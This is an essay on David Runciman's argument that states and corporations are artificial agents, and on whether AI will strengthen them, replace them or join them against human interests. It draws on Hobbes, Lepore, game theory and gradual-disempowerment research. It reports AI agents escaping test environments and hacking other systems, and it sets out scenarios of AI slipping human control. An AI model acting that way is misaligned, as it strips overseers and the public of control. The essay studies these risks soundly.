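# David Runciman on what happens when AI joins states and corporations

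## Why Runciman calls states and corporations artificial agents

David Runciman is a British political theorist who studies the history of ideas about democracy and the state. He taught at Cambridge until 2024, when he left to concentrate on his podcast, *Past Present Future*. The University of Cambridge's *Professor David Runciman* page now lists him as an honorary professor. In *The Handover* (2023), a book about AI that begins in the seventeenth century, he argues that people have been building powerful artificial versions of themselves for hundreds of years, in the form of modern states such as the UK and China and corporations such as BP and Amazon. All his predictions about AI start from the point that these older creations already dominate the world it is entering. Comparing them to AI seems odd at first because states and corporations, unlike computers, are made up of people.

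Runciman had first presented the idea to machine-learning researchers in December 2017, in a talk at their annual conference, NIPS, titled *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017). In an account of the trip for the London Review of Books the following month, he described the corporation as another artificial thinking machine, one that takes in information and produces decisions that do not reduce to what any individual put in. His example was Uber, which carried on after its co-founder Travis Kalanick left. He made the case again in January 2020 on the technology writer Azeem Azhar's podcast, in the episode *Superintelligence Already Rules the World* (2020).

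Both titles describe these organisations as thinking or intelligent. By 2023 Runciman had become more careful, at least in print, because of how he reads one book.

### The artificial man

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in Paris during the English Civil War. Runciman explains its argument in *Hobbes On The State*, a Talking Politics podcast lecture from spring 2020. People want to stay alive, so every reasonable person has grounds to seek peace. But each also has the right to judge what their own safety requires, and their judgments differ because two people heading for conflict each see the other as the danger. So they strike first, sometimes against threats that don't exist. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else to let one ruler, either a monarch or an assembly, decide for all of them what counts as peace. The ruler promises nothing in return, since the agreement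 is only among the ruled. Until they make it, they are a multitude of individuals and not yet a "people". Having a single representative turns the multitude into one person.

The agreement creates something new, a state that makes laws and goes to war and is neither the king nor the subjects. Earlier writers had asked whose side a state was on. Machiavelli opened *The Prince* by dividing all states into republics, which belong to the citizens, and principalities, which belong to a ruler. Hobbes wanted to remove this choice because he thought people who kept making it ended up in civil war.

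Hobbes described the state as a machine. At the start of *Leviathan*, he wrote that the heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels, and that human skill can go further and build an "Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than natural people, to protect them. Runciman asks how literally to take this and considers some modern names for it.

A state is like a machine in that it has workings that make it reliable, and it can break down but does not fall ill or grow old as its members do. "Robot", a word that came into use only in the 1920s, may seem the obvious name for it, but a robot can be seen and touched, and a state cannot. The giant at the front of *Leviathan*, whose body is a crowd of tiny people, is a picture of something that has no body. In *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), a review of Runciman's book, Bryan Appleyard calls such a thing a mechanical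 fiction and quotes Runciman's explanation that people believe in it because its organisation gives it a machine's efficiency.

"Algorithm" is a better term. An algorithm is like a recipe, which nobody can eat but which produces food when followed, and the state might likewise be a procedure for producing safer and healthier people. Runciman never quite rejects this comparison. In November 2023 he still told the journalist Helen Lewis, in the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, that democracy is an algorithm with inputs and outputs. But he added that the outputs have power because of the machine behind them. The word "algorithm" leaves out that machine, which carries out the procedure as a cook carries out a recipe.

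In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of science George Dyson proposed that Hobbes had imagined a distributed artificial organism. Runciman interprets this as a neural network, in which everyone's thoughts combine through the institutions of the state to produce something greater than their sum. He calls it a nice idea but rejects it, because Hobbes never gives the state an intelligence of its own, any more than he gives one to a watch. If anything, Hobbes thought groups were stupider than their members. His evidence included rioting crowds, posturing parliaments, the Thirty Years War and the English Civil War. He preferred monarchy but knew that a monarch might be an idiot, and he wanted a state that would run even under one.

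Runciman settles on the term "artificial agent" for something that people have made and that can act in the world in its own right. States, corporations and AI systems all qualify. Hobbes's term was "artificial person", and Runciman traces "person" back to the classical *persona*, a mask. A masked actor has a presence on stage that belongs to the actor and the mask together. The state has that kind of presence on an enormous scale. Its decisions may be no wiser than those of the people who staff it, but they reach much further. Runciman calls this "superagency", in deliberate contrast to superintelligence.

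### Acting without thinking

The definition rests on a distinction between thinking and acting, which Runciman illustrates with a management-training exercise. A team has to cross a carpet that stands for a river, using a few sheets of paper as islands. The gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone, so the members have to agree on a plan and form a sort of bridge with their bodies. The exercise needs both a collective mind and a collective body, but plenty of group activity needs only one. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids were a collective body, since nobody consulted them about the work. Mathematicians who pool their insights on a hard problem form a collective mind without having to act as a collective body. The same distinction applies to machines. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing that it does so.

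Runciman can therefore leave mostly open the question of whether a state has a mind, and he has a political reason to be wary of it. People who claim to know what a group thinks have often used that claim to silence members who disagree. He expects people in charge to use a computer's answers the same way. Yet he is sure that states and corporations are more than the sum of their members, and that people who overlook this will fail to hold them responsible for what they do.

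Not everyone who uses the comparison is this cautious. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that superintelligence is already all around us, in corporations and democracies and also in religions and cultures. Blake Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a friendly review of *The Handover*, has Runciman calling the state and the corporation "artificial intelligences", which is looser than the argument Runciman makes from Hobbes. (Runciman is looser himself in conversation. He told Lewis that the first line of *Leviathan* says the state is a robot.)

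The difference affects the predictions, because if states are strong but not especially clever, AI offers them intelligence they lack rather than more of what they already have. Runciman allows for exceptions. Engelsberg Ideas quotes a passage on the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet in which a well-run democracy might reach a genuine collective intelligence that the Leviathan never can. A state might achieve this under good conditions, but it doesn't need collective intelligence to be a state.

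In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review for the New Statesman, Oliver Eagleton (2023) complains that a book about the artificiality of the state never properly defines "artificial", and that the word seems to mean little more than "collective". The complaint has some merit. A chess club with a constitution and a bank account could also count as something that people made, that has rules, and that acts in its own right. The definition of an agent therefore doesn't by itself single out states and corporations, or explain why they should resemble computers more than they resemble a medieval guild. Runciman needs a further feature to do that, and he thinks he has found one.

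### Why Rome was not a robot

Ancient Rome, as republic and empire, lasted longer than any state that exists today, and the Catholic Church, a corporate body, has lasted two millennia. Both were human creations with powers far beyond those of any member. Runciman nonetheless says that Rome was not a robot. He grants that modern states and corporations have some connection with such forebears, as deep-learning systems do with the mainframe computers of the last century, but says they have more in common with smart machines.

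Modern states and corporations differ from earlier forms of organisation because people can copy them. Before the modern period, it was very hard to move a way of organising collective life from one place to another. Modern states and corporations have spread almost as if by mechanical reproduction, and Runciman infers that there must be a blueprint. Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous but share few other attributes, so they must have something else in common.

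A form that spreads like this cannot depend on the particular people in it. This is the idea of the impersonal state, which keeps working whoever holds office and is not the instrument of any one person. Eagleton objects that real states have always served a particular class. Runciman told Lewis that states and corporations are efficient because they are impersonal, and that Donald Trump is dangerous because he makes the American machine personal. Companies also become more impersonal as they mature, as Apple did when Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs.

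When Runciman spoke to Lewis, OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman took this as proof that a company's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in the machine or the intelligence of the staff. However smart Altman was, his opponents had a majority on the board. But Altman was back in the job within a week, which suggests that impersonality is a matter of degree, even in the sort of organisation Runciman had called slightly robotic.

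Eagleton makes two objections to the claim about copying. The first is that feudalism spread across large parts of the world, so pre-modern forms were not all unique. The second is that "replication" is a poor word for what connects the British state with the Bolivian one, given how far colonialism, conflict and revolution shaped them. The first objection is the weaker one, because Runciman's introduction says only that transplanting such forms was very hard. The second is more serious. A form that an empire imposes by force is still a copy, but its spread is weak evidence that it works regardless of people and place. Denmark and South Korea do not settle the matter because both are successes, and a fair test would include countries where the same offices and constitutions produced very little. Runciman half concedes this when he remarks that copying looks easier than it is. He can safely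 claim that the modern form can be transplanted, though how well it then works varies a great deal.

### Two singularities

The term "singularity" comes from arguments about AI that Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), trace to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993, Vinge urged people to prepare for a moment when AI would advance rapidly from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, with goals of its own, and transform the human condition.

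Runciman uses "singularity" mainly to mean a transformation. His First Singularity is the change in human life that modern states and corporations helped bring about from the seventeenth century onward. Economic growth had been close to flat for millennia, then surged in the past two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, huge cities appeared in unpromising places, and ordinary people gained the schooling and leisure once reserved for an elite. He acknowledges that this change already has other names, including the Industrial Revolution and capitalism, and that its benefits are unequal and perhaps unsustainable. He claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" it. The dates are consistent with that, since he places the start of the modern state in the seventeenth century, well before growth took off, and that of the modern corporation in the eighteenth and nineteenth. The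 claim also fits what he told Lewis, that powerful states combined with powerful corporations are usually what triggers extraordinary growth.

The Second Singularity is the change that AI may bring, comparable to the first in the size of its effect on human lives. The first took centuries and involved nothing like a machine that makes itself cleverer, so it cannot be used to predict how fast the second would go or by what route. It is a precedent for people remaking their own condition through things they built and only partly controlled.

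Calling states and corporations artificial agents also places them before AI in a sequence, and Runciman's predictions depend on that sequence more than on any likeness between a ministry and a computer. States and corporations came first and then made AI possible. He calls them both its forerunners and its begetters. The American military created the network that became the internet, which Runciman attributes to states' greater willingness to take risks in wartime, when they will waste huge sums on bad ideas and taxpayers cover the losses. Companies did much of the remaining work. At the 2017 conference, the stars were brilliant individuals such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and brilliant programs such as its chess-playing AlphaZero, but behind both, he wrote in the London Review of Books, stood super-powerful corporations that were neither.

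Runciman thinks that if the Second Singularity comes, states and corporations will still dominate the world. He wants people to ask how AI will interact with these existing artificial agents, as well as what it will do to human beings, because he thinks those relationships will decide what happens to everyone else. It is a historical fact that states and corporations came first and paid for the computers, but the claim that they will still be in charge when AI matures is a forecast, and Runciman has not always sounded so sure of it. In the spring of 2020, early in the pandemic, he introduced Hobbes to his Talking Politics listeners and said that the age of the modern state might just be starting to unravel.

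## Will AI strengthen states and corporations or replace them?

Even if states and corporations still dominate the world when AI matures, they may not benefit equally. In the introduction to *The Handover*, Runciman expects increasingly intense battles between them for the benefits of AI. He notes that the Chinese state and Chinese companies already approach this differently from their American counterparts, and that the EU and India have their own approaches. Each is trying to steer the future through its government and its companies, and Runciman asks whether AI will help or hinder them.

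There are at least three possible answers to whether AI will empower states and corporations or supplant them: states could keep the upper hand, corporations could gain power at the expense of states, or AI could undermine both. Runciman does not present these possibilities as a list, and his introduction gives no probabilities for them. He also imagines states, corporations and AI systems cooperating in ways that exclude people, which is a different worry because only people would lose. The first two outcomes would both count as empowerment, but living in a world run by states with AI would be very different from living in one run by companies with AI.

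### An army and a currency

Lewis and Runciman began their discussion of the contest between companies and states with the East India Company, which ran its own military. Runciman said that even the most powerful companies of 2023 lacked an army and a currency because states had kept their monopoly on both. When Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook would launch a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. Runciman thinks the American state is still the most powerful robot in the world because it has nuclear weapons and the dollar.

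Libra took a little longer to fail than Runciman suggested. Facebook announced it in June 2019, and the project struggled on under another name until it sold its assets in January 2022. But it still failed, even though Facebook had more users than any country has citizens.

The East India Company is a more awkward example for Runciman. A corporation can evidently have an army for a long time if a state lets it. The British state took over the company's forces only after the rebellion of 1857. So states have to keep enforcing their monopolies. But Runciman gave Lewis a reason to think that companies can profit from those monopolies instead of challenging them. He said that much of Silicon Valley's money comes from services that capture government agencies. His example was Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir. Thiel is a libertarian who makes his money from the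 state, and he understood that the state has the best monopoly.

States can also steal AI they did not build. Introducing her interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez says security experts at the major AI labs have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could take anything it really wanted. A government could also take AI openly. *Entries Tagged "AI"*, the AI archive of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (2026), reposts a Guardian essay in which he and Nathan E. Sanders argue that the US should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. That would be more of a rescue than a conquest. Runciman reminded Lewis that in 2008 the people who ran the banks rushed to the state for help.

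Governments have begun to use AI in work that only a state can do. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in Westminster, reveals that a large language model wrote some of the wording of a British act of parliament. The officials who knew kept quiet about it. When the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the UAE was set to be the first country to use AI to write laws, they were tempted to reply that Britain had got there first. The amount of machine-written text was small, and parliament still had to pass it. But a civil service that comes to rely on such models also relies on whoever supplies them, and it can become dependent without any minister choosing that.

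### Lepore's Artificial State

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore thinks that corporations are already taking over. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) describes the artificial state, which she believes is succeeding liberal democracy. In an August radio interview, transcribed in NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she says that private corporations now own and control public discourse and are taking over many functions of nation-states, using machines to run them. She calls this government by machine instead of by consent. Jennifer Szalai's New York Times review, *Rule by automation* (2026), quotes a shorter definition from the book: "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations".

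According to Szalai, Lepore traces the Artificial State to a sensible desire for government to run more smoothly. That desire led from counting people in a census to giving them identification numbers, and eventually to treating them as impediments to the next data centre. Lepore told her radio interviewer that opinion polling had similarly harmless beginnings, with George Gallup's pollsters knocking on doors, then switching to the telephone once enough Americans had one. She thinks things changed by the 2010s, when technology executives came to believe that their power was above the nation-state's and that they answered to no government.

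Runciman calls every modern state artificial, while Lepore sees the liberal nation-state as human, a matter of voice votes and raised hands, and calls only its successor artificial. Szalai finds this picture of the old order a bit sentimental, and remote from the life of someone in a badly paid job who rushes to vote before the polls close. Hobbes gives another reason to doubt Lepore's contrast, because he describes the state as a machine that people set up by agreement, so it governs by machine and by consent at once. If he was right, people already lived under a machine, and the change is that private companies own it.

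Runciman and Lepore also differ about who is in charge. According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, Lepore thinks a handful of billionaires, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, steer the Artificial State, which only appears to be machine-driven. She holds more generally that individuals, societies, cultures and ideas, not machines, drive history, according to her publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). Runciman distrusts explanations that start with individuals. He told Lewis that people look for human decision-makers because they are more comfortable with them, and that someone with a brilliant idea will not take over much without a company.

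Runciman does worry about personal rule, but he sees it as a failure of the impersonal machine. In 2023 he was unsure whether Musk could keep running his companies as a personal fiefdom or would give way to duller managers, as other founders had. Musk has since become one of Lepore's main villains, and Szalai notes that he named himself Technoking of Tesla. If men like him end up governing, the result will resemble the principalities Machiavelli wrote about, which belonged to a ruler, more than the modern corporation.

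Lepore's evidence supports only part of her case. In the interview she cites research on the erosion of democracy since the arrival of social media, and adds that the damage is worst in healthy democracies because elsewhere there is less to unravel. This is evidence that companies' products have harmed democracy, but not that states have lost power to companies, since a government that turns authoritarian may well grow stronger. And in the definition that Harvard FAS gives, the state works with corporations to automate public discourse.

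More direct evidence of corporate gains comes from Washington. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a Bloomberg report that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is the first outsider top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides call when they consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. The firm has $90 billion in assets, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen spent $5.5 million on electing Donald Trump in 2024. A firm with this access has little need of an army to influence policy, but its access depends on one party's officials, who can withdraw it.

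### The contest in 2026

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did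 not announce a pause.

Up to a point, the companies behaved much as a security agency would wish, telling the government before the public and keeping the details secret. But the agency reportedly made a request where it might have given an order, and the request concerned discoveries that the companies had made and then chosen to report. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Armies send orders and banks move money over encrypted networks, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which have neither an army nor a currency, had learned something that mattered to the security of armies and currencies.

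A government can stop a currency like Libra by refusing permission, because a currency is no use until banks and the public adopt it. A mathematical discovery can be used as soon as someone has it, so Libra is a poor guide to a case like this one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), writing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

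The European Commission also relies on permission, and it recently gained more power to withhold it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, published in The Next Web that month, describes these powers. The EU has leverage over American AI companies because they want to sell to Europeans. Its currency adds little to that leverage, and an army, which it lacks, would not add much either.

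The Commission may soon use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. It's hard to know how effective the powers are until the Commission fines a company or takes a model off the market.

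Runciman's argument from armies and currencies therefore holds best where a company needs a state's approval to issue money or sell a product, and is weaker where the state needs information the company has. In 2023 he could treat the US government as plainly the stronger party. By the end of 2026 it was still stronger in most respects, but it was learning about internet security flaws from two private firms.

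### Whether organisations will still set the pace

All the parties to these disputes are organisations, but in his review of *The Handover*, Smith also sees a danger that AI could escape their control. He writes that AI has already helped states to watch their citizens and companies to manipulate consumers, but that it may soon undermine the power of both by acting on its own initiative and increasing its own intelligence. Runciman put the emphasis elsewhere when he spoke to Lewis, saying that if killer robots do come for people, it will be because people lost control of the political and economic machines that organise the world. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 slightly support Smith's worry, though hacking another system is much less than displacing a state.

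Whether AI could go that far while states and corporations are still adjusting to it depends partly on speed. Two forecasts published on 10 November 2026 differ sharply on this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

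The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, by contrast moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

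These forecasts are partly about different things. AI could outperform every AI researcher in 2027 while tax offices and hospitals took another decade to reorganise around it. Kapoor and his colleagues would then be right about most of society, and Runciman would be right that states and corporations decide how AI reaches people. The AI Futures Project's evidence comes from the kind of organisation best placed to use AI, doing work where results are fairly easy to measure, so it is a limited guide to how quickly a foreign ministry could adopt AI.

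The underlying disagreement is over whether very capable AI would have to wait for organisations. Governing is among the most open-ended kinds of work, since it involves judging what voters will tolerate and whether a rival is bluffing. If the chasm that Kapoor and his colleagues describe persists, AI could keep finding flaws in encryption and still be unfit to replace a government. But if AI beats top experts at virtually everything, the chasm will have closed, and slow organisations will restrain AI only to the extent that it still needs their money, computers and permission.

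Even on the faster forecast, states and corporations matter at the start. The lab whose research is speeding up is a corporation, and a deliberate slowdown would require companies to agree to it or governments to impose it. Very rapid progress would therefore probably strengthen a few companies first, and replace states and corporations only later, if at all. Runciman's assumption would then hold at the start of a Second Singularity, but perhaps not for long.

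### What Runciman has said since the book

Runciman has more recently argued that democracy will survive, but that the version that served for half a century no longer suits the pressures it faces. He makes this argument in *Rethinking democracy*, a European Council on Foreign Relations podcast conversation with the council's Mark Leonard. The pressures they discuss include changing technology, demographic change and rising inequality. His claim is milder than his suggestion in 2020 that the age of the modern state might be starting to unravel.

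Runciman often interviews guests on his podcast, *Past Present Future*. In March 2026 he finished a series on societal collapse with Luke Kemp, author of *Goliath's Curse*. They discussed what makes states and corporations "the agents of doom" and how humans can fight back. The phrase implies that these older artificial agents are dangerous, which Runciman also assumes in *The Handover*, but Kemp was the one answering the questions. In February Runciman had talked to S. M. Amadae about how the risk of nuclear war intersects with other threats, including AI.

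He came closer to the subject in October 2026 with a series on his podcast, *Past Present Future*, about transhumanism, the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In the 11 October episode, he and his guest, Duncan Bell, discussed whether supercomputers pointed to new human possibilities or to human obsolescence, and why transhumanism moved from the political left to the right. These questions concern what earlier generations hoped and feared, and asking them doesn't commit Runciman to a forecast. But he also opened *The Handover* with the fear of human obsolescence, which he applied to states and corporations as well as to AI.

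## How states and corporations with AI could escape human control

While states and corporations compete over AI, people can hope to play one off against the other. Near the end of his introduction to *The Handover*, Runciman considers the worse possibility that states, corporations and AI will cooperate and "exclude human beings from their considerations". He argues that all three are inhuman, so they may have more in common with each other than with people. He asks what would happen if the state combined its power with the computer's in ways people could not control, and adds that this may already be happening.

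He poses this as a question, not a forecast, and gives it one paragraph there. In his Irish Times review, Paschal Donohoe (2023), then Ireland's minister for public expenditure and president of the Eurogroup, enjoyed the book but wished Runciman had speculated more about how states, corporations and AI would relate to each other. Kirkus Reviews describes the Second Singularity more starkly, as the point when machines do people's thinking for them and discover that humans are disposable.

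Runciman doesn't set the scenario out as a formal argument, but it has roughly this shape:

1. States and corporations already act in ways that no individual controls.
2. They have needed people to make them work, and this has kept them partly tied to human interests.
3. AI can do the work of those people.
4. So states and corporations with AI may stop needing people, and the tie may break.

Donohoe denies that states and corporations have a life of their own, because they do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. He is right that they would vanish without people, but they can depend on people in general without being under anyone's control. A single voter cannot stop a war, and a small shareholder cannot usually change what an oil company does. Runciman accepts that states and corporations have not so far entirely escaped their human origins and make-up, but he doesn't assume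 that this will last.

### A game of chicken

Runciman's clearest example of a state with a reason to remove people from its decisions comes from nuclear strategy. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He told Lewis that mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters the others by threatening to retaliate, is such a game. One way to win is to have a robot press the button, because a robot won't have qualms, and a rival that knows this will know it has to swerve.

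The table shows the temptation, using illustrative numbers that are not Runciman's. Two states are heading for a crisis. Each chooses beforehand whether to leave the decision to people, who will back down if the alternative is war, or to a machine that never backs down. Each cell gives State A's result first and State B's second.

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to a machine |
|---|---|---|
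| **A keeps people in charge** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A hands over to a machine** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If state B keeps people in charge, state A does better by putting a machine in charge. B's leaders will give way, so A scores 1 instead of 0. B can reason the same way about A. If both put machines in charge, neither machine gives way and both states score −100.

If B already has its machine, however, A should keep its people and accept the small loss. The advantage therefore goes to the state that commits first and makes sure its rival knows, because a machine kept secret can't deter anyone. With these numbers, A should hand over only if it thinks there is less than a 1 in 100 chance that B has done so or is about to. Even with such a strict threshold, two governments could easily commit in the same month, each confident that it was first.

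Real states can also remove people a few at a time. Runciman described China and the United States as in an arms race where each wants to signal, perhaps in a confrontation over Taiwan, that it has fewer humans in its process than the other. Removing one more officer from the chain of command might add only a little risk. Each side could keep matching the other's cuts and approach the bottom right-hand corner of the table without deciding to go there.

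Runciman gave Lewis no evidence that this is why China invests in AI weapons, and there is some evidence that the American and Chinese governments both see the danger. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But they set up no way to check compliance, and the agreement doesn't cover the many other kinds of weapon that a war over Taiwan would involve.

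Removing people has another drawback, which is not in the table. Runciman said that AI appeals to states and corporations because it removes human error, but people also catch machines' errors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. But human qualms are not a dependable safeguard. Lewis brought up an old thought experiment in which the nuclear code is implanted in a bodyguard, so a president would have to cut the bodyguard open before launching a strike that would kill 80,000 people. Runciman doubted that this would stop Donald Trump.

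### Four catastrophes

Runciman took four catastrophic risks from the existential-risk movement, which studies things with a small chance of ending everything: nuclear war, killer robots, catastrophic climate change, and a biological disaster caused by terrorism or error. In 2023 he told Lewis that all four are in the hands of states and corporations. He thought nuclear war was the most neglected. A leader can start one only because states have built complex bureaucracies that carry out the order, though people imagine that a mad leader would be the cause. In *The Handover*, Runciman writes that if the world ends through war or the exhaustion of natural resources, "it won't really be us who did it".

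This claim is strongest for nuclear weapons, which only states have. For climate change, Runciman cited a rough estimate that 100 corporations are responsible for 70 per cent of carbon emissions, but he noted that their responsibility is more often indirect, as when customers burn the fuel a company sold them. The claim is weakest for bioterrorism, since a small group might carry out an attack that every state was trying to prevent. Even with nuclear war, blaming the structure can go too far, because people designed it and somebody would have given the order.

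These catastrophes could all happen while states and corporations still needed people. AI researchers have written about how that need might disappear.

### How the tie could break

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism that Runciman's paragraph leaves out. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces the people they depended on. The paper does not cite Runciman, but it quotes an earlier description of corporations as machines with a single purpose.

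Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People influence them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because an economy needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. This implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

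States depend on people for money, force and administration. Governments that rely on taxes have a reason to educate their citizens and help them prosper. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence helped push states towards mass education and wider political rights.

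AI could weaken all of these ties. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and the government will have less reason to invest in people. AI surveillance could detect unrest before it becomes a protest, and with autonomous weapons, governments would not have to rely on soldiers who might side with the protesters. Laws that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for people to follow without its help. Elections might continue as before, but with politicians asking AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. The British officials who kept quiet about the machine-written wording in an act of parliament took a small step in this direction.

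Governments and companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A country that relied on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind one that used AI, and a company that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to a less careful rival. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes the replacement harder to resist.

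Some obvious remedies make the problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They might still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs.

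Runciman presents cooperation between states, corporations and AI as an alternative to competition, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition pushes people out. This can happen without anyone forming an alliance or the AI systems wanting anything. The closest they come to describing an alliance is an idea from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is quicker, and end up in a closed loop that needs neither human workers nor human customers.

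The best historical evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and can afford to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and has remained one. A state's need for taxpayers may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work or fight. Explicit influence may therefore matter more than Kulveit and colleagues think, at least where it is already well established.

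By one estimate, labour's share of American GDP has been around 60 per cent for over a century. By a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, so the economy still needs them. A sustained fall in these shares would be an early sign of gradual disempowerment, though it could have other causes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they commonly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who were losing their jobs might well interrupt it, by electing a government that restricted AI or by making the country ungovernable. A lot depends on which jobs go first. People will have leverage when they most want to use it if AI replaces office workers while governments still need human soldiers and police, but that leverage may already be gone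 if governments automate their security forces first.

### Whether AI can replace officials

All of this assumes that AI can do the work. Farrell and Shalizi, who do not cite Runciman either, deny that AI will lead to a bureaucracy without humans. They are arguing against people with some influence in Washington. Shortly after Trump won his second term, one of the two asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person answered that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026, so most of the jobs would have to go anyway.

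Farrell and Shalizi's most basic objection is that officials have to choose between goals with no common measure. In the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer can optimise once somebody tells it what to maximise, but no calculation can establish how many hospital beds a tank is worth. Offices also constantly adjust to one another and revise their goals as they discover what is possible, rather than simply carrying out a plan from the top.

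They also point out that AI, like bureaucracies, works from simplified summaries of the world, which always leave something out. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Officials whose careers depended on an AI's assessment would have similar reasons to feed it flattering documents. Dictatorships also punish open dissent, which destroys the data they would need to predict it.

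Their other objection is that a statistical model trained to perform well on average will do worse on rare cases, and may give no sign that its output is unreliable. A human official who meets a strange case can reconsider what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm may apply it with misplaced confidence.

These are good reasons to think that AI would govern badly, but people might still let it govern. Human officials have no formula for comparing tanks with hospital beds either. They choose, and other people can argue with them or remove them. An AI could also choose, though it would be harder to know whom to argue with. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might completely automate some bureaucratic processes. They also tentatively predict that bureaucracies using large language models will be "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents hope", partly because nobody can tell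 what information the models are discarding.

This concession helps Runciman. A state could escape human control because its AI works brilliantly, but also because its AI works poorly and nobody understands why. Putting AI in the positions from which people used to refuse orders or notice mistakes would be enough, even if some officials remained. Runciman doesn't make this reply himself, but it fits his view that states are strong without being especially clever.

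A related objection is that AI is the wrong sort of thing to be anyone's ally. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should see large models as a technology for using information that others have accumulated, not primarily as intelligent agents. If so, a state can no more form an alliance with AI than with a library. This counts against Runciman's talk of cooperation, but most of the danger remains, because a state with good enough AI might still need far fewer clerks.

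### Escape from whom?

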